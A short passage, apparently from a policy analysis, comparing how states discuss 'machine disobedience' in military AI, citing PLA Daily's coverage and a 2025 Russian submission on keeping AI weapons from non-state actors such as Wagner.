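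The countries can't be ranked fairly on machine disobedience because the amount they publish differs too much. *PLA Daily* prints thousands of articles about AI, and a few speeches or inspection reports can't be expected to cover as much. Russia comes closest to discussing a machine in the wrong hands. Its 2025 submission calls for maximum security against unauthorised access and for keeping AI weapons away from "non-state actors who could use them for illegal purposes". Wagner would fit that description, but the Russian state had armed it, so such a rule would help the Kremlin only if it also applied to forces the Kremlin had created.
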